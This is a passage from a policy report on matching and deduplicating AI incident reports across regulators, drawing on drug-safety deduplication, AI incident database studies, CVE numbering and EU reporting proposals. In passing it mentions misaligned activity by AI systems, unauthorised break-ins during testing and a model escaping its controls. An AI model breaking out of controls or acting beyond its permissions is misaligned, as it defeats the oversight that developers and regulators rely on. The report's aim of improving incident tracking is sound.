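Overall precision can be high even when precision for particular groups is very low. Barrett and colleagues ran both versions on every pair of reports from each of three countries. The doctor then read 15 of the flagged pairs for each country and version.

| | African country A | African country B | European country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19,042 | 4,363 | 1,004 |
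| *Old version* | | | |
| Pairs flagged | 42,933 | 1,969 | 30 |
| Reports left after removing duplicates | 13,363 | 3,503 | 976 |
| True duplicates among 15 pairs | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| *New version* | | | |
| Pairs flagged | 409 | 137 | 21 |
| Reports left after removing duplicates | 18,756 | 4,243 | 987 |
| True duplicates among 15 pairs | 6 | 13 | 6 |

In country A, the old version of the software would have removed 5,679 reports, or 30% of the total, but none of the 15 flagged pairs the doctor read was a true duplicate. The sample is small, so as many as 18% of the flagged pairs could still have been true duplicates. Even then, an analyst who trusted the software would probably have discarded thousands of separate cases.

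The likely cause is that the reports were so similar, because large public health programmes give many people the same drugs at around the same time. In one pair that the old version wrongly matched, a man and a woman had taken the same three drugs and had the same reaction within a day of each other. The drugs and the reaction were rare worldwide, so the old version treated the agreement as strong evidence of a duplicate, even though about one in six reports from that country mentioned the reaction.

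Using the country's own rates helped a lot, but nine of the 15 pairs the doctor checked from the new version's results for country A were still wrong. Uppsala Monitoring Centre advises users to interpret deduplicated data carefully when the reports come from mass treatment programmes, such as those for tuberculosis.

Incidents from a few AI developers could be just as uniform. If each of the 100 organisations that OpenAI notified of misaligned activity had reported its own case, the reports would form 4,950 pairs. Both reports in each pair would involve the same developer and similar conduct, perhaps within a few weeks of each other, but hardly any pairs would be duplicates. A method that calculated rarity across all developers might rate the shared details as rare and merge many of the reports.

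Using each developer's own rates would probably help less than using country A's own rates did, because a developer may have only ten filings, while country A had 19,042 reports.

### High accuracy, low precision

*Accuracy* is the share of all pairs, matching or not, that a method classifies correctly. It is a poor measure for this task because nearly all pairs are unrelated. Country A's reports make 181 million possible pairs, and the old version flagged 0.02% of them. Even if every flag was wrong, its accuracy would have been about 99.98%, not counting any duplicates it missed.

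In *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) warn that a method can seem accurate but have limited practical value when its target is rare. They also warn against test sets with an unrealistic balance of matches and non-matches. If half of the pairs in a test are duplicates, a method has few chances to raise a false alarm, and its precision will be much higher than in real use.

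The correct labels can be uncertain too. In the vigiMatch study, the doctor and a second researcher labelled the same flagged pairs, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each of them had called half of the pairs duplicates, a kappa of 0.67 would mean they disagreed on about one pair in six. Barrett and colleagues explain that the evidence for duplication varied widely between reports, so their guidelines left room for judgement. The 54% precision therefore depends partly on one doctor's judgement.

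### Adding news reports to known incidents

In *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), Russo, Orlando and colleagues tested whether software could help editors at the AI Incident Database match new reports to existing incidents. They used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from an October 2024 copy of the database. For each of 475 test reports, the software ranked the existing incidents by how closely their titles and descriptions resembled the report.

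| Method | Right incident in the top three |
|---|---|
| Overlap of words | 58% |
| Overlap of words, with extra search queries from a language model | 70% |
| Two models that read the report and the incident together | 51% and 67% |
| Three models that turn each text into numbers and compare those | 97% to 98% |

The best model ranked the right incident in the top three 98.2% of the time, or 77.2% when given only titles. It is small enough to run on a single workstation, so a regulator could use a similar model without sending confidential filings to an outside company.

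Short descriptions didn't hurt the results. The shortest quarter of the reports scored 98.8%, slightly higher than the rest. This is only mildly reassuring for AI filings, because even a short news story usually names a company and describes what happened.

In another experiment, the researchers added the training reports in date order, in five steps. The score rose from 92.1% to 95.3% overall, but fell to 88.3% at the third step. Since a real database also grows over time, 95% may be a better guide to performance than 98%.

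The biggest limitation is that every test report belonged to an incident already on the list, so the software never had to recognise a new one. Each of the 815 incidents had a first report, so for about 21% of the 3,805 reports, the right answer on arrival would have been "none of these". First reports would make up a much larger share of regulatory filings, because most incidents would have only a few filings.

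The test may also have been easy. Each incident had almost five reports on average, so the model had probably seen other reports on the same incident during training. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their software ignores details outside the text, such as an incident's category, and they have yet to test it in the editors' work. It could still save editors time, since a person can quickly check three suggestions and reject them all if none match.

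### Sorting reports without a list of incidents

Merged reports don't come with a list of incidents, so the software has to work out which reports belong together. Zhang, Ye and colleagues tried this on a large collection of AI news in *RiskNet* (2026). A language model extracted details from each report, such as the AI system, the people or organisations involved, the time, the place and the outcome. A classifier then compared each report with the ones most like it, and the software grouped reports only if every pair in the group matched.

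The researchers tested the method on reports about 351 known incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. It found 82.2% of the pairs that were about the same incident, but only 50.6% of the 14,959 pairs it labeled as matches were correct. These figures imply that about 9,200 of the 244,489 test pairs were true matches. Labeling every pair as different incidents would therefore have been 96.2% accurate, almost the same as the method's 96.3%.

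The test was hard because the unrelated pairs were reports that looked especially similar, as FDA reports from the same safety review do. The final groups were better than might be expected from the pair results. The average overlap between each real incident and its matching group was 0.895, where 1 is perfect.

The software produced 476 groups for the 351 incidents, so counting groups would have overstated the number of incidents by 36%. A good overlap score doesn't guarantee an accurate count, so tests of a method meant for counting should measure the error in the count directly.

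The grouping rule also had a large effect. In an early experiment, the researchers let matches chain together, and one group ended up with more than 260,000 of the collection's 264,776 reports.

RiskNet includes only reports that identify a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system and a time or place. Of the 9,561 reports from the two incident databases, 6,124 passed this screening. Some of the rest were general discussions of AI risk, but others may have described real events too vaguely to pass. A Californian filing that didn't name the model might also fail, so matching methods may perform worse on such filings than they did in the tests.

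### Language models that judge pairs

Another option is to show a language model two records and ask whether they describe the same thing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Scale and Generation*, 2026) tested this on nine sets of record pairs, including products, publications, books and films. They trained open models of several types and sizes and compared them with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that received instructions but no training examples. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 100.

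The best type of trained model scored 87.7 on average, compared with 82.0 for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini is an old model, so current ones would probably do better.

Trained models can perform poorly when forms differ. One of the sets pairs book records from two sources that use different fields, as the European and Californian forms do. In 82% of the true matches in the test, the combination of fields had never appeared in the training data. One type of trained model scored at most 65.1 on this set and another scored 91.5, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.0. A regulator with no labelled filings might therefore do better with a general-purpose model than with one trained on other forms.

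Similar records of different things also lowered the scores. On product records, the best model's score fell from 88.9 to 83.9 when the share of especially confusing cases rose from 20% to 80%. On another dataset, the score of one type of model fell from 97.6 to 85.0 as the model's size increased. The researchers found that larger models could rely too heavily on shortcuts, such as treating two records with the same title as a match. A model could make the same mistake with reports of two different AI incidents if both were titled "unauthorised access during testing".

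These scores would probably be lower in a real pool, because true matches make up 9% to 42% of the pairs in the nine sets, a much larger share than in a real pool. Suppose a model has 88% precision and 88% recall on a set in which 18% of the pairs match. It wrongly flags about 2.6% of the non-matching pairs. In the 60-record pool, the same error rates would produce about 18 true matches and 46 false ones, so precision would fall to 28%. Actual precision might be higher, because the test sets contain mostly similar-looking pairs, while many pairs in the pool would involve different developers.

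Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used a language model to merge the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into a set of 9,001 incidents. The model judged whether pairs of records described the same incident. Two more runs checked each match without access to the earlier answer, and the majority answer was final. Repeating the check reduces random errors, but a misleading record can cause the same error in all three runs.

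Dates are also a problem in their data. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents they studied in detail, the records didn't report when the harm began, so they had to use the date under which a database listed the incident. That date can be far from the event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that articles about an incident often appear months or even years later. A method that relies on close dates could easily miss duplicate reports whose listed dates are far apart.

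### A feasible test for AI filings

None of these tests closely resembles a pool of confidential filings. The WHO's drug reports also contain few identifying details, but there are millions of them. The news stories are about AI incidents, but they usually include names and a full account of what happened. A pool of filings would have few records, submitted on several different forms, and many would describe similar but separate incidents. Outsiders also couldn't check whether reports had been matched correctly.

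Outsiders could still build a reasonable substitute from 100 well-documented public incidents, including lookalikes such as Anthropic's four break-ins. For 50 of them, two people working separately would each write a mock filing. One would use the European list of required details and only the facts available in the first few days. The other would use California's four items and the facts available after 15 days. The remaining 50 would get one filing each.

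This would give 150 filings and 11,175 possible pairs, of which 50 would be true duplicates. The organisers would know which pairs were duplicates because they had assigned the incidents, so they wouldn't need experts to agree on labels. If a method found 45 of the 50 duplicates, its estimated recall would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. With only 20 duplicates, as in the 60-record example, finding 18 would give an interval of about 68% to 99%.

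The organisers should feed the filings to each method in date order and include "new incident" as a possible output, an option that the test on the AI Incident Database left out. They should report precision, recall and the error in the incident count, overall and for each developer. Without separate results for each developer, good results for most of them could hide a failure like the one in country A.

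Two people should also try to match the filings without seeing the answers. If they can't either, the forms probably need another field, and better software would help little.

Regulators could then repeat the test on real filings without releasing them, by running the method on their own computers, asking each developer which of its filings concern the same incident, and publishing only the scores. They would need to ask about all of a developer's filings, because asking only about flagged pairs would not reveal links the method missed.

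Mock filings may be easier to match than real ones because their writers don't risk being sued. The organisers could ask each writer for a second version that meets the legal minimum but reveals as little as possible. Comparing how well the two versions are matched would show how much vague filings reduce the chance of finding duplicates.

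## Shared case numbers, single filing and rules for merging

Matching software has to guess which reports describe the same incident because the reports have no shared case number. If developers put the same number on every report of an incident, much of this guessing would be unnecessary. Drug regulators have had such a number for years, but it solves only part of the problem.

### The worldwide case number

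Companies and authorities exchange drug reports in E2B, an electronic format from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common technical standards for medicines. In the version that ICH (2013) describes, every report has the sender's own number for the case and a worldwide unique case number, which the first electronic sender creates and later senders must never change.

If a company reports a French case as FR-companyname-12345, both fields contain that number at first. An authority that passes the report on puts its own number in the first field and leaves the worldwide number in the second field unchanged. If the company sends the case to ten authorities and someone later merges their databases, all ten records have the same worldwide number. Follow-up reports keep it too, even if the company has changed its name.

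The format also has a field for other numbers that earlier senders gave the case. A separate field lists reports to read together with this one. ICH's examples are a mother and child who both had reactions, siblings with a common exposure, and several similar reports from one reporter. The European Medicines Agency considers this field particularly effective for confirming that similar cases are not duplicates. Filings on Anthropic's break-ins could use such a field to show that the events were related but separate.

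The worldwide number identifies a chain of reports, not a patient. If a patient writes to an authority and the doctor writes to the company, the authority and the company are both first senders, and each creates its own worldwide number for the same case. The same happens when two companies enter a case from the same journal article. Independent reports like these are a common cause of duplicates, so many duplicates would remain unlinked even if everyone used the number correctly.

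Kiguba and colleagues recommend consistently using worldwide numbers as the main way to identify cases. Their advice is based on descriptions of good practice, and they do not estimate how many duplicates it would prevent.

### How reliable transmitted numbers are

The best evidence comes from the WHO's database, where some reports list a case number from an earlier transmission. Barrett and colleagues looked for other reports with exactly that number. They found about 65,000 matching pairs and, in a preliminary check, estimated that 76% of such links were correct.

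An error rate of about one in four is surprisingly high for an exact match. One cause is that some organisations use plain numbers, so unrelated cases can share a number. The researchers therefore accepted only numbers that began with one of 30 prefixes that clearly indicated a country, such as "DE-" or "FR-". The 65,000 pairs are those left after this restriction, but it is unclear whether the 76% estimate was made before or after it.

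The links also covered few of the duplicates. The new software's detection rate implies about 950,000 true duplicate pairs among the drug reports, so 65,000 links would cover at most about 7% of them. Only one of the 100 drug pairs that the doctor checked had such a link, and four of the 100 vaccine pairs did. All five were true duplicates, and the software would have flagged them without the link.

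Barrett and colleagues therefore treat a cited number as one piece of evidence instead of merging reports automatically. A pool of AI filings could avoid accidental matches more easily, because a handful of developers could each have their own prefix. But a prefix wouldn't help if the person filing left the number blank.

### What CVE numbers identify

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which began in 1999, gives each software security flaw a shared number. For example, CVE-2021-44228 identifies a flaw in the logging software Log4j. Hundreds of organisations, including software makers, can assign numbers within their own areas. They can reserve a number while the details are still secret, which lets several companies refer to the same flaw before anyone publishes a description. If two numbers turn out to cover the same flaw, the programme rejects one and points readers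 to the other.

AI regulators could copy both the reserved numbers and the redirects, but a CVE number identifies a weakness, not an event. Attackers used the Log4j flaw to break into many organisations, and all of those break-ins share one CVE number. If Anthropic's four break-ins shared a fault in the test setup, a CVE-style system might give the fault one number, but counting the incidents would require four. A filing could include both kinds of number, as long as nobody used the fault number to remove duplicates.

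The CVE list is also public, so someone who finds a flaw can search for an existing entry before asking for a new number. A victim who reports an AI incident to a confidential office has no list to search.

### Building a master case

Databases that share case numbers still need rules for handling duplicates once someone has found them. The European Medicines Agency has a detailed procedure for this, which involves treating every new report as a possible duplicate and checking it against the cases already on file. The agency recommends daily checks to prevent a backlog.

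Software may suggest pairs of possible duplicates, but a person must confirm them. If the reports conflict or contain too little information, the reviewer asks the sender or the original reporter. If no answer arrives before a legal deadline, the reviewer enters the report as a valid case and keeps investigating. Reviewers also record the pairs they reject, so that nobody has to assess them again unless new information arrives.

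Once a reviewer has confirmed a duplicate, an organisation can produce a *master case*, the single record that analysts count, in two ways. It can promote one of the existing cases and deactivate the others, which stay in the database for audit, or it can create a new case that combines the information from all of them. The agency's own database, EudraVigilance, uses the second method. The original cases remain linked to the master and can still receive follow-up reports, but analysts use only the master when they look for warning signals. In both methods, the master lists the numbers of all the cases beneath it.

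The second method suits AI filings better because several offices and companies may keep updating their own reports. It also makes a wrong merge easier to undo, since the originals remain intact.

The agency's rules for combining information are mostly common sense. If one report gives a detail and another leaves it blank, the master includes the detail, unless a more recent report clearly contradicts it. If two terms describe the same reaction, the reviewer may choose the more specific one. When reports conflict and nobody can resolve the conflict, the reviewer may enter one value, or sometimes an average, and explain the disagreement in the narrative. Applied to the water-plant example, the procedure might produce this master case:

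| | European record | Californian record | Master case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 28 February | 5 March | 28 February, with a note that 5 March was the day of discovery |
| People hurt | Two | One | Two, after confirmation from the developer |
| Model | Named | Blank | Named |
| Internal use | Blank | Yes | Yes |

An average would be absurd here, because 1.5 people can't be injured. Someone has to telephone the developer.

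Corrections don't always reach everyone who holds a copy of a report. If several partners sent EudraVigilance the cases grouped under a master case, the agency doesn't have to tell them that it considers the cases duplicates, so their own databases may keep the duplicates. Similarly, the AI Office could link two reports in its files while they remained separate in a national authority's database.

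### Which version to count

After merging, the water-plant incident counts once, whichever version an analyst uses. But the latest European report dates it to February and the Californian one to March, and the two give different numbers of people hurt. Monthly figures and injury totals therefore depend on which version the analyst uses.

The European Medicines Agency lets an organisation base the master case on the first case it received, the most detailed case, or one it has already sent to partners. The agency also asks that the master contain the most accurate and up-to-date information. This is sensible for investigators, but it can distort trends because older incidents have had more time to collect updates.

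Suppose ten incidents happen in each half of a year. In each half, the first reports describe four as serious, and follow-ups six months later show that two more were. At the end of the year, the latest versions would show six serious incidents in the first half and four in the second, an apparent fall of a third, even though each half actually had six.

An analyst could avoid this by comparing all incidents at the same age, for example by using the version on file 90 days after the first report. The analyst would have to wait until the newest incidents are 90 days old, and the database would have to keep every version with its date instead of overwriting old reports.

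A rule that keeps the most complete record of each incident would usually keep the European version, because only the EU requires regular updates. Incidents reported only in California or New York would keep their early errors. Comparing the severity of these incidents with that of incidents reported in the EU would then partly measure how well developers had updated the files.

Some later versions of reports will show that there was no reportable incident, especially under New York's 72-hour deadline. Drug companies can withdraw a report by sending a *nullification*. An AI pool needs a similar label, so that a withdrawn report stays on file but is no longer counted.

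### One filing instead of several

It would be simpler if developers had to report each incident only once. The EU is considering this for cyberattacks and data breaches. In 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would operate. A company would submit one notification to satisfy several laws. Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting* explains that companies could also retrieve their notifications and add to them. The system would take effect no sooner than 18 months after the law is approved.

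The proposal doesn't cover AI incidents. *Digital Omnibus package*, from the law firm Bird & Bird, lists rules on network security, personal data, financial firms' computer systems, electronic identification and critical infrastructure. *Regulatory Simplification*, from the telecoms company Telefónica, describes AI incident reporting as "not yet included". The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) has asked the EU to add the AI Act and require one harmonised template.

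The single entry point may never exist in this form. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want an entry point in each member state instead, plus an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has its own position. The Council would also amend the AI Act as part of the package, but that doesn't mean AI incident reports would go through the national entry points.

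National entry points would reduce repeat filing within each country, but an incident affecting 12 countries could still lead to 12 notifications unless the planned provisions on cross-border reporting prevented it.

#### Less work and fewer conflicting versions

With a single filing, a developer would write one report and correct it in one place. All recipients could then see the same date and number of injured people, which would prevent the disagreement between the European and Californian records of the water-plant incident.

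There is little direct evidence of how many duplicates single filing prevents. The European Medicines Agency only forecast that simpler reporting rules in November 2017 would significantly reduce duplicates, though never eliminate them. The 2025 change to American crash reporting isn't a clean test either, because officials narrowed the reporting criteria at the same time.

#### Lost accounts and dependence on one office

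A second source can add facts that the first report lacks, as with the aircraft collisions with wildlife, or report an incident that nobody else did. Wei and Heim describe a study of an emergency department in which healthcare staff identified most new incidents, but patients, families and risk managers helped to identify others. If single filing meant that only the developer could report, the regulator would lose these accounts and the second list it needs to estimate how many incidents are missing.

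This is a reason to limit single filing to repeat reports from the same company. Customers, victims and outside researchers should still be able to report separately.

In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to the European entry point in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that a central store of reports on security weaknesses would be an attractive target, and that a failure of the system could disrupt reporting across the EU. They also argued that companies trust their national cybersecurity teams, which receive notifications and also help victims during an attack. Most organisations operate in only one or a few member states, so a central portal would do little for them.

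These governments were defending the role of their own agencies, but the security argument applies at least as strongly to frontier AI. A report might explain how a model escaped its controls through a flaw the developer had not yet fixed. A single recipient could also be reluctant to ask for reports. Wei and Heim point out that regulators sometimes avoid requesting incident reports that might reflect badly on them.

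A report filed once can still go to several agencies, however. In the United States, the Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of many kinds of accident and passes them to the relevant agencies, such as the environmental regulator for pollution and the railway regulator for train accidents. An AI reporting centre could work similarly. If it gave each incident a number and every agency kept that number, the agencies could hold separate files on the same incident and still link them.

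The six governments preferred to start by aligning deadlines, templates and definitions and agreeing on a common set of data. CADE's *EU cybersecurity group agrees common templates for NIS2 incident reporting* describes templates already agreed for the EU's main network security law. The Commission plans to make these templates mandatory. For counting AI incidents, a common template with a shared case number would probably achieve much of what a single portal could, and regulators could introduce it sooner.

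The OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents would be a natural place for a shared case number. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. *From deepfake scams to biased AI* gives four examples of the mandatory criteria: the description, the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's connection to the incident. These four would help someone understand an incident, but none would identify it across databases.

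### When a federal report replaces a state report

California and New York both allow a federal reporting scheme to replace their own. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that intends to follow the designated federal rules instead must declare this to the office. After that, breaking the federal rules also breaks the state's law.

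The federal scheme doesn't have to send reports to California. Suppose ten incidents a year are currently reported to the state, and every developer then switches to the federal scheme. California's count could fall from ten to zero even if the number of incidents stayed the same. To continue the series, an analyst would have to add the federal figures and know when each developer switched.

Under New York's version, developers who use a federal scheme must send the state copies of their federal incident reports, according to Davis Polk. New York's own count would therefore remain usable, but a database that merged federal and New York records would contain each of those incidents twice. These duplicates should be easy to find if the copies keep the federal case number.

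For now, this is hypothetical. When the New York law was passed, Davis Polk noted that no such federal reporting standard existed.

### Matching confidential files

Nobody can remove duplicates from anonymised totals after publication, so officials have to match the confidential records first.

Incident databases should also match reports before removing identifying details. Anonymised drug reports sometimes contain too little detail for even a human reader to match them, but the national centres that sent them often have much more. Barrett and colleagues suggest checking for duplicates when a report arrives, while all the details are available.

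If offices can't share whole reports, they could exchange only case numbers. Suppose the AI Office has nine incidents, California has seven, and four numbers appear on both lists. Together, the offices know of 12 incidents, and neither has revealed what happened in them.

This works only if developers use the same number in both filings. It wouldn't match a witness's report, which has no developer number, or a European report that uses one number for five incidents that are numbered separately in California. Also, if a developer numbers its incidents in order, anyone who sees incident 37 can tell that there were 36 before it. A prefix for the developer followed by random characters would avoid that, and a final check character would catch most typing errors.

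Even a list of case numbers may count as confidential, but a developer can tell each office where else it has filed. That would provide the same links between reports without any exchange between governments, as long as the developer answered honestly and kept its answer up to date.

Offices could also match encoded fields. Each office would use the same one-way function to turn details such as the developer, date and type of incident into a string of characters. The offices would then compare the strings. If two strings match, the underlying details almost certainly do too, but nobody can reverse the function to read them.

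This has two serious problems in a small pool. The first is that someone can guess the details. Six developers, 365 dates and four types of incident give only 8,760 combinations, and a laptop could encode them all in under a second. A secret key would stop outsiders from doing this, but the offices that held the key could still guess each other's details.

The other is that small differences produce completely different strings. The strings for 2 March and 5 March wouldn't show that the dates are close, so the two water-plant filings wouldn't match. One office could encode every date within three days of the one in its record, which would link these filings but also produce more accidental matches. This method would fail once the European follow-up moved the start to 28 February. A reviewer also couldn't check a doubtful pair without asking to see the reports.

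Hospitals and statistics offices use more sophisticated encodings because they have to link records on millions of people. For forty AI records, it would be technically easier to let one or two officials with permission from every office read the files in a secure room and report only which ones match, though this would be legally difficult.

### A procedure for a small pool

No regulator appears to have tested the following procedure for AI incidents. It is an inference from the evidence on drug reports, crash reports and matching methods, and it assumes a pool of a few dozen serious incidents.

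1. The developer gives each incident a number as soon as it begins to investigate. The number has a unique developer prefix and goes on every filing and follow-up, in every jurisdiction. Nobody changes or reuses it.
2. Each filing lists the other authorities that have received a report, with their case numbers if the developer knows them. A separate field lists related incidents that should remain separate.
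3. When a report arrives, an official compares it with the existing records and reads every likely pair. If the evidence is unclear, the official asks the developer, records the decision and reopens it when new facts arrive.
4. The office links confirmed duplicates to a master case and keeps all the originals, including their dates and earlier versions.
5. The office publishes the number of records and the number of incidents, along with the number of pairs it couldn't resolve.

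In the water-plant example, the developer's number would immediately link both first filings and the European follow-up. The two news stories wouldn't have the number, but an official could link them to each other because both name the plant, and then to the filings because the second also names the model and mentions two injured people. The pool would have five reports of one incident.

The official also needs to read records that share a number, because a developer has an interest in a low incident count and could put several unrelated events under one number. Even an honest developer may group events differently from a regulator. In a case like the 100 organisations that OpenAI notified of misaligned activity, the developer could use one number for the common cause and add a suffix for each affected organisation. Analysts could then count either causes or affected organisations, as long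 as they state which.

New York's new office could require the first two steps by regulation. Developers could also adopt them voluntarily in every jurisdiction, because no known list of required details prevents them from adding a case number.

The office might publish figures of 34 records and 30 incidents, with two unresolved pairs counted as separate incidents. If both pairs are duplicates, there are 28 incidents, so the office should give the range as 28 to 30. It should also state which version of each report it used and whether any reporting rules changed during the year.
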